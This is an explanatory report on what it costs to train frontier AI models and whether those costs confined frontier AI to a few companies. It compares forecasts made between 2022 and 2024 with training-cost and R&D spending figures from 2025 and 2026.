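# Did the cost of computing limit frontier AI to a few companies?

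## What does it cost to build a frontier model?

A frontier model is an AI model at or very near the highest level of general capability available at a given time, and a company that builds one is a frontier developer. Building one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on expensive chips. Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers, executives and officials expected the cost to confine the most capable AI to a few very rich companies. For example, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected training runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could pay for. Testing that expectation requires first deciding what to count, because people use "the cost of a model" for at least four different sums. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, the largest is about twenty times the smallest.

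### Training, and why more of it tends to help

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a list of numbers called parameters and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes on disk according to Our World in Data. Ordinary computers can store that much, so a trained model is easy to copy even though training it is very expensive. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, paying for the chips to run it but not for the training.

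Pre-training is the first stage and usually the largest. The developer feeds the model a significant share of all the text on the internet, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model's predictions come closer to the words that actually followed. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. They first train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reasoning model is one trained, largely by RL, to work through a problem at length before it answers.

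The final training run produces the released model. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates make up much of the public evidence on AI costs, distinguishes this run from the experimental runs that prepare for it, often called "derisking runs".

Computation is measured in FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. The total for pre-training is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By that rule, GPT-3's training took about a trillion operations per token. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ operations in total. Ostrovsky calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

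Developers pay for so much arithmetic because a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, both cited by Cottier and colleagues, found this by training many models of different sizes. The curves are known as scaling laws, though they are not laws in the physicist's sense. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by a roughly similar proportion, so steady progress requires exponentially growing compute. But prediction error tracks useful ability only loosely, and the curves assume a fixed training method. A better method shifts the whole curve, so that reaching the same ability takes less compute.

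Building a frontier model takes chips specialised for doing vast numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units, named after their original use) from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Nvidia H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000, six times the price of the company's 2016 flagship, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. The hyperscalers, the few companies that own the most data centres, have the largest numbers of them. By Epoch AI's count, these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Developers without their own chips mostly rent them by the hour.

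### From operations to dollars

Hourly rental gives a simple way to turn a count of operations into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write Epoch AI's formula as follows:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

FLOP is the run's training compute. Peak FLOP per second is the speed the chip could reach if it never paused. Denain and Wu use 9.89×10¹⁴ for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak used for useful training arithmetic. It always falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Everything before the last term gives the number of GPU-hours, and the last term converts them to a cost.

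A training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $800 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. At that utilisation, a chip with a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second does about 1.25×10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would need about 400 million GPU-hours.

Two of the inputs are soft. Denain and Wu put utilisation in pre-training between 15 and 35% and the price between $1.50 and $3.00, and across those ranges the bill for the same run varies almost fivefold:

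| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.84 billion | $1.12 billion | $1.69 billion |
| 15% | 936 million | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |

The cost also depends on the kind of training. In RL the model has to write out its attempts before they can be graded, and writing text uses a chip's arithmetic units poorly. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for RL in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. The difference suggests how little outsiders know about the real figure. At 10%, the example's 5×10²⁶ operations would cost $2.8 billion. Lower numerical precision reduces the cost. For training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, Denain and Wu raise the chip's peak to 1.51×10¹⁵ operations per second, which lowers the cost of the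 original example to about $525 million.

Computing power has no single price. SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In October 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 at the smaller providers Runpod and Lambda and $5.97 for prepaid blocks at Amazon. Large customers seldom pay list price, and rates depend heavily on the length of the commitment. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year ones, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Two developers could therefore pay quite different amounts for identical runs on identical chips in the same month.

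xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, also took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, but its estimated cost is lower than the example's. Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. These figures imply that the chips delivered about 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is high. The developers of BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, reported 48% on an earlier chip. xAI may have done part of the work at lower precision, or one of the inputs may be inaccurate. Epoch AI warns that it relied on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

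### Four sums for one model

The formula gives what it would cost to rent the GPUs for the final training run at cloud prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* used this method to estimate a cost of $78 million for GPT-4.

A company that owns its chips still has them after a training run, but they are worth less. The amortised cost includes that loss of value. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more per dollar, and they add the cost of electricity. A 1,000-hour run therefore uses up a little under 4% of the cluster's value at the start of the run. For GPT-4, they estimate an amortised cost of $40 million, about half the rental figure, and a gap of that size is typical of the models they studied. The rental figure is higher because cloud prices also cover the provider's buildings and profit, and because published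 prices exceed what big developers pay under private agreements. For Grok 4, however, Epoch AI got $490 million by both methods.

Amortised costs depend heavily on the equipment's expected useful life. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, the yearly cost is about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortised estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, but they could check very few against actual spending. One was for Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, whose logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Both of their estimates for it were too low, at $1.5 million for rental and $0.7 million amortised.

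The purchase price of the cluster is far larger than either, since someone has to pay for the whole machine before training starts. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware behind GPT-4 at $800 million. The gap between purchase price and amortised cost depends mainly on how long the run lasts. To finish the 400 million GPU-hours of the worked example in 90 days, a developer would need about 186,000 chips, or $6.3 billion at the H100's launch price, before paying for servers and networking. A 180-day run would need half as many chips. The rental bill is $800 million in both cases. These sums leave out the building. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

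Full development cost includes experiments, failed attempts, and research staff's salaries and shares, all of which the other three measures omit. To allow for experiments, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. There was little evidence for that factor. BLOOM's developers had used about 63% of their compute on smaller models, and OPT's developers put their total at roughly twice the main run. Later figures suggest that the factor can be higher. At the three companies Denain and Wu examined, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending, although that spending covers all of a company's research, not just the work on one model.

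With the factor applied, GPT-4's amortised hardware cost was $90 million over the whole project. Cottier and colleagues' summary of the work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), divides the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra into 47–67% for hardware, 29–49% for research staff and 2–6% for energy (the paper gives 64% as the upper end for hardware). If GPT-4's hardware share was in that range, its full development cost was between about $135 million and $190 million.

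| What people call the cost of GPT-4 | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Rental cost of the final run | $78 million | Stanford HAI |
| Full development cost | about $135–190 million | derived from Cottier and colleagues' hardware figure and shares |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

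These shares are from the GPT-4 era, and much of the staff share was equity. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%. More recent figures cover whole companies rather than single models, so they are only loosely comparable. In Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending by two Chinese developers, staff made up about 15% of expenses and R&D compute 45% at MiniMax, compared with 23% and 59% at Z.ai.

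### Why the choice of figure matters

The choice between rental price and amortised cost can even reverse a ranking. Stanford HAI estimates that Gemini Ultra cost $191 million at rental prices, well over twice as much as GPT-4. Its amortised cost was $30 million, less than GPT-4's. Google trained it on TPUs, chips it designed itself, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost the company only about $5,000 each. Both comparisons are sound within their limits. The rental price is what an outsider would have to pay for the computing, while the amortised cost estimates what Google gave up by using its own chips.

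Much of the disagreement over who can afford to build a frontier model comes from counting different costs. A start-up that rents computing power doesn't have to buy the hardware, but it must pay for experiments and staff as well as the final training run, so the cost of that run understates how much money it must raise. A hyperscaler that buys the hardware can use it again for the next model or to serve customers, so charging the full purchase price to one model overstates that model's cost. A developer following the leaders may be able to skip many of the experiments because others have already found out what works, so the cost of the final run is closer to what it must spend.

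The cost of one developer's final training run is not comparable with another's cluster or research budget. Comparing GPT-4's rental cost with the price of its own cluster, for example, would suggest a tenfold saving that did not exist. Executives' statements can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". This most naturally means the final run and excludes the research before it. Cottier and colleagues projected that the amortised cost of a single final run, the smallest of the four sums, would reach a billion dollars by 2027.

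## What was predicted between 2022 and 2024, and on what reasoning?

The billion-dollar projection is the best documented of the forecasts that researchers, executives and regulators made in these years. Some forecasts covered only what a frontier model would cost. Others also predicted who could pay for one, and a few said that nobody could catch the leaders after a certain date. The cost forecasts were based on good data, but the claims about catching up had much less data behind them, and at least one of the companies making them was raising money at the time.

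### What a frontier model would cost

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked in *AI and Compute* how long the growth in training compute could last. OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated what models on that trend would cost to train at Google's cloud rates. The cost would have been about $450 million at the end of 2021. It would have reached $13.25 billion, the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023 and exceeded US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed US GDP by May 2027.

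Lohn and Musser concluded that growth in computing would slow within two or three years, and perhaps already had, because nobody would spend enough to sustain it. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they described as within the means of a nation-state. They also warned, but did not forecast, that if research came to depend on the largest models and a few organisations kept those models to themselves, the result could be "oligopolistic markets", meaning markets with only a few sellers.

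Later estimates assumed slower growth. In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024), Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said that compute was growing about fourfold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so costs were roughly tripling each year. Extending the trend gave a median of $140 billion for the hardware behind the most expensive model of 2030. Sevilla called this "a naive extrapolation" and did not offer it as a forecast. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI had calculated that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s, nearly a decade after Lohn and Musser's date. Heim didn't expect this to happen, since a training run that cost even 1% of GDP would have to produce something very capable.

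Executives gave shorter timetables. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost "more than" $100 million, but didn't say what the figure included. It is higher than the estimated cost of renting the hardware for the final training run, and would be consistent with the full cost of development.

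Sources report different versions of Amodei's forecast, and the differences affect how it can be tested. In June 2024, Amodei told TIME that the generation of models due later that year would cost around $1 billion to develop. The article, *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*, then gives a figure of $10 billion, which is TIME's own extrapolation. Cottier and colleagues cite Amodei as expecting a single training run costing close to $1 billion in 2024 and "up to ten billion-dollar training runs" in the next two years. The quoted phrase could mean up to ten runs at $1 billion each or runs costing up to $10 billion each.

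The most careful forecast came from Cottier and colleagues in May 2024. They took 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and fitted a line to the amortised cost of the final training runs. The cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, it would rise from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 to about $1 billion at the start of 2027. Growth at the low and high ends of the interval would give about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

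The purchase price of the hardware had grown about as fast, at 2.5 times a year. At that rate, it would rise from $800 million for GPT-4's cluster to about $26 billion for a cluster at the start of 2027.

Amodei's timetable had costs rising roughly tenfold a year, much faster than this trend. Ben Cottier told TIME that costs might well grow faster than the historical rate for a couple of years and then return to it.

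### Who would be able to pay

Cottier warned in TIME that the cost of competing would end up "cementing the power of already powerful firms". TIME listed Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as able to keep pace, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the backing of such companies, and a few other well-funded groups such as the Technology Innovation Institute, which the United Arab Emirates government funds. This short list seemed to be shrinking, as Microsoft had hired most of the leadership and staff of Inflection AI, a start-up in which it was the biggest investor, in March 2024.

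Anthropic had made a stronger claim a year earlier, in an investor pitch deck that the news site TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wrote that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion in 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

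The deck's numbers are a little odd. Anthropic expected the new model to take on the order of 10²⁵ operations, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which was already out, took about twice that. At the price per operation implied by Stanford HAI's rental estimate for GPT-4, 10²⁵ operations would have cost around $40 million. So either most of the billion was for other things, presumably chips, experiments and staff, or the count of operations was very rough. Anthropic also had a reason to put the claim about catching up strongly, because investors are more likely to fund a company if they believe that it will soon be too late for others to enter, though this doesn't make the claim false.

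At an event in Delhi in June 2023, an investor asked Altman whether a small Indian team with about $10 million could build something substantial. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" (large general-purpose models that others can adapt to particular uses), but added that they should try anyway. The question was about a team with about a tenth of what GPT-4 had cost, though people often quote the answer as if it covered every rival.

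Vipra and Korinek (2023) made the fullest economic argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They found that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training is a large fixed cost and each further use of the model costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers needs to recover $10 from each, while a rival with 10 million customers needs to recover $100.

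Other advantages also favored a few companies. One model can serve many industries with small changes, and the companies that moved first already had the chips, the data and the few engineers who knew how to build at that scale. Vipra and Korinek also noted that the handful of companies then developing the most advanced models all had links to established technology giants.

In a less often quoted part of their forecast, they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, because older chips are cheaper and easier to get and far more engineers know how to build such models. They thought that even the cost of matching the best models of 2023 would not keep rivals out for long, and that the serious barrier was the cost of building larger ones.

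The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more cautious. Its staff spoke to more than 70 developers, business users, academics and other groups before publishing a report in September 2023. *AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes possible outcomes ranging from a good one, in which many independent firms compete to produce leading models, to a bad one, in which limited access to inputs leaves "only a handful of firms" able to do so, and these firms could then impose unfair prices and terms. The CMA said it was not predicting either outcome.

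It had evidence for both. Few organisations could pay for pre-training without outside money, and some of the people it spoke to complained that larger companies got priority access to big clusters. But smaller developers were finding investors. The French start-up Mistral AI had raised $113 million when it was four weeks old.

By April 2024 the CMA was openly worried about companies that were already powerful. Its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) identified three risks. Companies that controlled critical inputs might withhold them from rivals, companies with large existing markets might steer customers towards their own models, and partnerships between the main players might strengthen their existing positions. This worry differs from Cottier's because a rival with plenty of money could still fail if its competitors were the only companies able to supply enough chips.

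### The reasoning in four steps

Most of these forecasts rest on some part of the same argument:

1. Compute: more capable models need more of it.
2. Capital: more compute costs more money.
3. Few funders: only a few companies can supply that much.
4. Reinvestment: the best model earns the most revenue, which pays for the next one.

| Who | When | Claim | Steps relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Growth in compute must slow; oligopoly is a risk | Compute, capital |
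| Anthropic, in its pitch deck | April 2023 | Nobody will catch the makers of the best 2025/26 models | Compute, capital and, by implication, reinvestment |
| Altman | 2023 | GPT-4 cost over $100 million; a $10 million team cannot compete | Compute, capital |
| Amodei | August 2023 | $1 billion models in 2024, perhaps $10 billion in 2025 | Compute, capital |
| Vipra and Korinek | September 2023 | Natural monopoly at the frontier, competition behind it | All four |
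| CMA | September 2023 and April 2024 | A few firms may control the inputs that rivals need | Few funders, extended to chips and data |
| Cottier and colleagues | May 2024 | Over $1 billion by 2027, for the best-funded only | Compute, capital, few funders |

The compute step had the most evidence, from both the scaling laws and the historical record. Lohn and Musser point out that between 2012 and 2018 better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of image recognition to one twenty-fifth, while the compute in the largest models grew 300,000-fold. Developers had relied far more on size than on better algorithms. The capital step rested on measurements by Cottier and colleagues.

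The claim that only a few could fund a frontier model was less well supported. It was based on who was paying in 2023, when Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and assumed that others would not pay similar amounts later. Whether they would depended on the returns investors expected, which can change quickly. Cottier and colleagues thought that even the leaders would struggle to raise enough money to stay on the trend unless investors came to believe in the returns.

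The argument depends most on reinvestment. Without it, the first three steps show only that few companies can lead at any one time, not that the same few must stay ahead, since a newcomer with enough money could buy the same chips. A lasting lead needs something that accumulates. Revenue could be one such thing, and *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes another, in which better models attract more users, whose data makes the models better still. Vipra and Korinek considered this effect fairly minor in 2023. They also raised the possibility that models might learn to improve themselves, in which case progress would be fast and sustained, and a lasting advantage would go only to incumbents that invested even more up front.

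Evidence soon emerged against the version that depends on revenue. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that by November 2024 OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Many observers thought the leading developers were charging barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. If so, sales of one model contributed little to the cost of training the next, and the leaders depended on investors as much as a newcomer would.

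The expectation also mattered for policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) treated compute as a way to govern AI, which is easier when few developers have enough compute to build frontier models.

### The case against

The best-known dissent was a leaked memo by a senior Google engineer, which SemiAnalysis published in May 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat, in business, is an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The engineer argued that neither company had one, because outsiders were already improving models quickly and at very little cost.

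This had become possible a few months earlier, when Meta made its LLaMA model available to researchers. Outsiders could now fine-tune LLaMA on examples of what they wanted instead of paying to pre-train a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made fine-tuning even cheaper by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The CMA lists the fine-tuning costs of three models based on LLaMA: $100 for Koala, $300 for Vicuna and $600 for Alpaca. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Alpaca's developers trained it on text that ChatGPT produced, in effect copying some of OpenAI's work.

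With experiments this cheap, thousands of people could each try something and build on whatever worked. The engineer thought that a large company could not match this with its own staff and should try to benefit from it. Meta was in the best position because outsiders were improving its model for free. On this view, a company would succeed by owning the ecosystem of tools and developers around a model, and would gain little by keeping the model secret.

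Vipra and Korinek answered the memo by citing Gudibande and colleagues, who had found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the original. The CMA noted that every one of the cheap projects started from a model that somebody else had paid to pre-train, so the method would keep working only if companies like Meta kept releasing good ones. These objections seem right about building the leading model, since nobody was going to build a better model than GPT-4 for $600. They are weaker against the idea that others could build models only modestly behind the best. The engineer had noticed that following in this way could be very cheap, which the forecasts of training cost did not address.

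Other sceptics doubted that the extra spending improved models enough to matter. Analysts at CSET estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to about 75%. If returns diminish that sharply, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is not far behind in practice. Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, told Meyer that small models could beat GPT-4 at narrow tasks such as turning a request into a database query. Many customers might therefore never need a frontier model.

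### Two effects of cheaper training

In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown published *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, an analysis that supported neither camp completely. Training a model to a given level becomes cheaper every year because chips and algorithms improve, and they identified two consequences. More actors can afford to reach that level, which they called the access effect. Every actor, including those who already spend the most, can also get a better model for the same money, which they called the performance effect. The leaders can therefore keep discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

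An example with round numbers shows how the effects combine. Suppose a capability costs $100 million in year 0 and this cost falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose too that the leader spends $100 million in year 0 and multiplies its budget by 2.4 each year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues measured. The last column shows what the leader's newest model would have cost with the chips and methods of year 0.

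| Year | Cost of the original capability | Leader's budget | Leader's model at year-0 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $240 million | $720 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $580 million | $5.2 billion |
| 3 | $4 million | $1.4 billion | $37 billion |

After three years, a start-up with $4 million can do what only the leader could do at the beginning. By then the leader has a model that would have cost $37 billion at the start, more than anyone could have paid. A reader could conclude from the second column that AI was becoming available to everyone, or from the last column that the leader was getting too far ahead to catch.

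The gap in this example can also be measured in time. The leader's training, measured at year-0 efficiency, grows by a factor of 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 each year. A rival that always spends a tenth as much as the leader therefore stays log 10 / log 7.2 = 1.17 years behind, or about 14 months. A rival that always spends a hundredth as much stays only 28 months behind.

A rival whose budget stays flat at $10 million a year reaches the original capability after about 25 months, but from then on its delay grows by a little over five months every year. Keeping up therefore depends more on whether a follower's spending grows as fast as the leader's than on how much it spends.

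This calculation assumes that better methods reach everyone at the same time. Rivals will be further behind than it implies if the leader can keep its methods secret, and closer if they can copy its models. It also assumes that capability depends only on the amount and efficiency of training.

In March 2024, the Washington think tank CNAS wrote that rising costs might produce an oligopoly at the frontier, but that capabilities would probably spread rapidly. Vipra and Korinek had expected much the same in 2023, and they were the first of the main forecasters to revise their view. By November 2024 they had counted 16 developers with models that placed above the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding, which they took as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".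 They still thought that economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

### Five claims to test

The general expectation that high costs would confine frontier AI to a few companies combines at least five claims, and some of them can be true even if others are false.

1. **Leading costs more than $1 billion.** In Cottier and colleagues' version this is the amortised cost of the largest final training run by the start of 2027. Amodei's version has the same sum arriving in 2024 and ten times as much in 2025. A company that spends a billion dollars on chips or on all its research has not confirmed either.

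2. **Only a few can lead.** None of the forecasters gave a number, which makes the claim hard to refute. TIME's list of six companies and one state-funded institute is the nearest thing to one.

3. **Latecomers cannot catch up.** One developer that starts late and reaches the frontier is enough to refute this in its general form. Anthropic's version is narrower. It concerns companies that did not train one of the best models of 2025 or 2026 and try to catch up afterwards, so its test has barely begun.

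4. **A frontier developer needs the backing of a hyperscaler.** Backing here has to mean investment or privileged access to chips. Almost everyone rents from the big cloud companies at some point, and an ordinary customer paying the market price is not what the forecasters had in mind.

5. **Followers fall steadily further behind.** The measure is the capability lag: how long ago the leaders reached the level that a follower has now. Few people stated this claim outright, and Vipra and Korinek's expectation of strong competition behind the frontier sits uneasily with it. But it follows if leaders can reinvest and followers cannot. A lag that stays the same for years would count against it, even if the followers never draw level.

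## Did the leaders' costs rise as forecast?

The most expensive training run with a public cost estimate is still Grok 4's, at about $490 million in July 2025, or about half the $1 billion forecast. Yet OpenAI expected to spend around $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in a single quarter. The forecasters had mostly estimated the cost of the final training run, which turned out to be a small part of the leaders' spending.

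### The largest known runs

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ five months later, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the record training cost in Epoch AI's database, adjusted for inflation, rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026.

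The true record may well be higher. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on the training of closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private, has been limited since early 2025. Guesses for the largest models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, reach about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders infer these figures from the chips the companies probably had, and the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

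At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of that size would cost about $1.3 billion. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and one year of that improvement would lower the cost to just under $1 billion. So if the guess is roughly right, at least one run has already cost $1 billion or very close to it.

### Amodei's timetable and the 2027 projection

Amodei had expected models to cost over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in 2025. If he meant the cost of a single final training run, the known figures are well below both forecasts. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent only about $500 million in 2024 on all the final runs behind its released models. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, a twentieth of the forecast for 2025.

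On a more generous reading, which counts everything it took to develop a model, the first half of the timetable is plausible. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and $1 billion of that could easily have gone towards one model. The second half still fails, at least at the two companies with usable figures. OpenAI's R&D compute for all its models was projected to cost $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's total expenses that year, including salaries, were about $9.7 billion.

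The projection by Cottier and colleagues has been more accurate. Their trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, starting from GPT-4's $40 million, gives about $310 million for July 2025. Grok 4 cost about 60% more than that. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record cost grew about 2.9-fold a year, the top of their confidence interval. But individual cost estimates can be off by a factor of three, so the difference may not be meaningful.

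By July 2026 the same trend line had reached about $740 million, and there was no newer run on the public record to compare with it. The projected date for a billion-dollar run, the start of 2027, is weeks away. Given the guesses about the 2026 models, such a run by then looks more likely than not, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

The forecast's hardware trend implied a cluster worth about $26 billion at the start of 2027. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has capital costs of about $35 billion, including the buildings. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. Clusters have therefore grown about as fast as projected, although a campus of that size is used for many things besides training one model.

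### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke that pattern and probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute improved models most. Before the techniques behind reasoning models appeared around September 2024, most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With those techniques, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because the starting amount was smaller.

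In an illustration from Epoch AI that uses round numbers, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, so the final run would cost about a ninth as much. For GPT-4.5 itself, Epoch AI expected a cost slightly below Grok 4's. The tenfold saving on pre-training is also rough, because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

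OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to GPT-4.5 itself and got an even better model. But post-training at scale needs many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a bigger model because the model has to attempt every task before anyone can grade the attempt. It also needs high-quality training tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

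GPT-4.5's reception probably also made a larger run less attractive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that many people found the model disappointing, which strengthened an existing suspicion that larger pre-training runs no longer paid off.

By then, most of the best models no longer came from the largest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from rival companies.

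Cottier and colleagues based their cost forecasts on the models with the most training compute rather than the models that performed best. Their trend could therefore hold even if a developer built the best model for much less money. GPT-5 was state of the art when it came out, and its final training run probably cost less than $500 million.

Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and once it made up a large part of total training compute, tripling it would nearly triple the total. Epoch therefore thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, training compute seems to have grown less than fivefold a year since GPT-4. At that rate, a training run would have reached about 4×10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, which is eight times the compute for Grok 4 and three times the guess for Mythos 5.

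The cost of development did not fall. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

### How little of the research budget goes to final runs

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing. The best evidence comes from Denain and Wu, who compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on R&D compute.

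To compare the cost of the final runs with those totals, Denain and Wu took the training compute of each model the companies had released, from Epoch AI's database where possible, and converted it into dollars using assumed chip utilisation rates and rental prices. Because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its models of calendar 2025. Where a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

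They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Each time, they used one utilisation rate and one price for all the models, because they thought these mostly reflect the market at the time. Separate draws for each model would have let errors cancel out, understating the uncertainty.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
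|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

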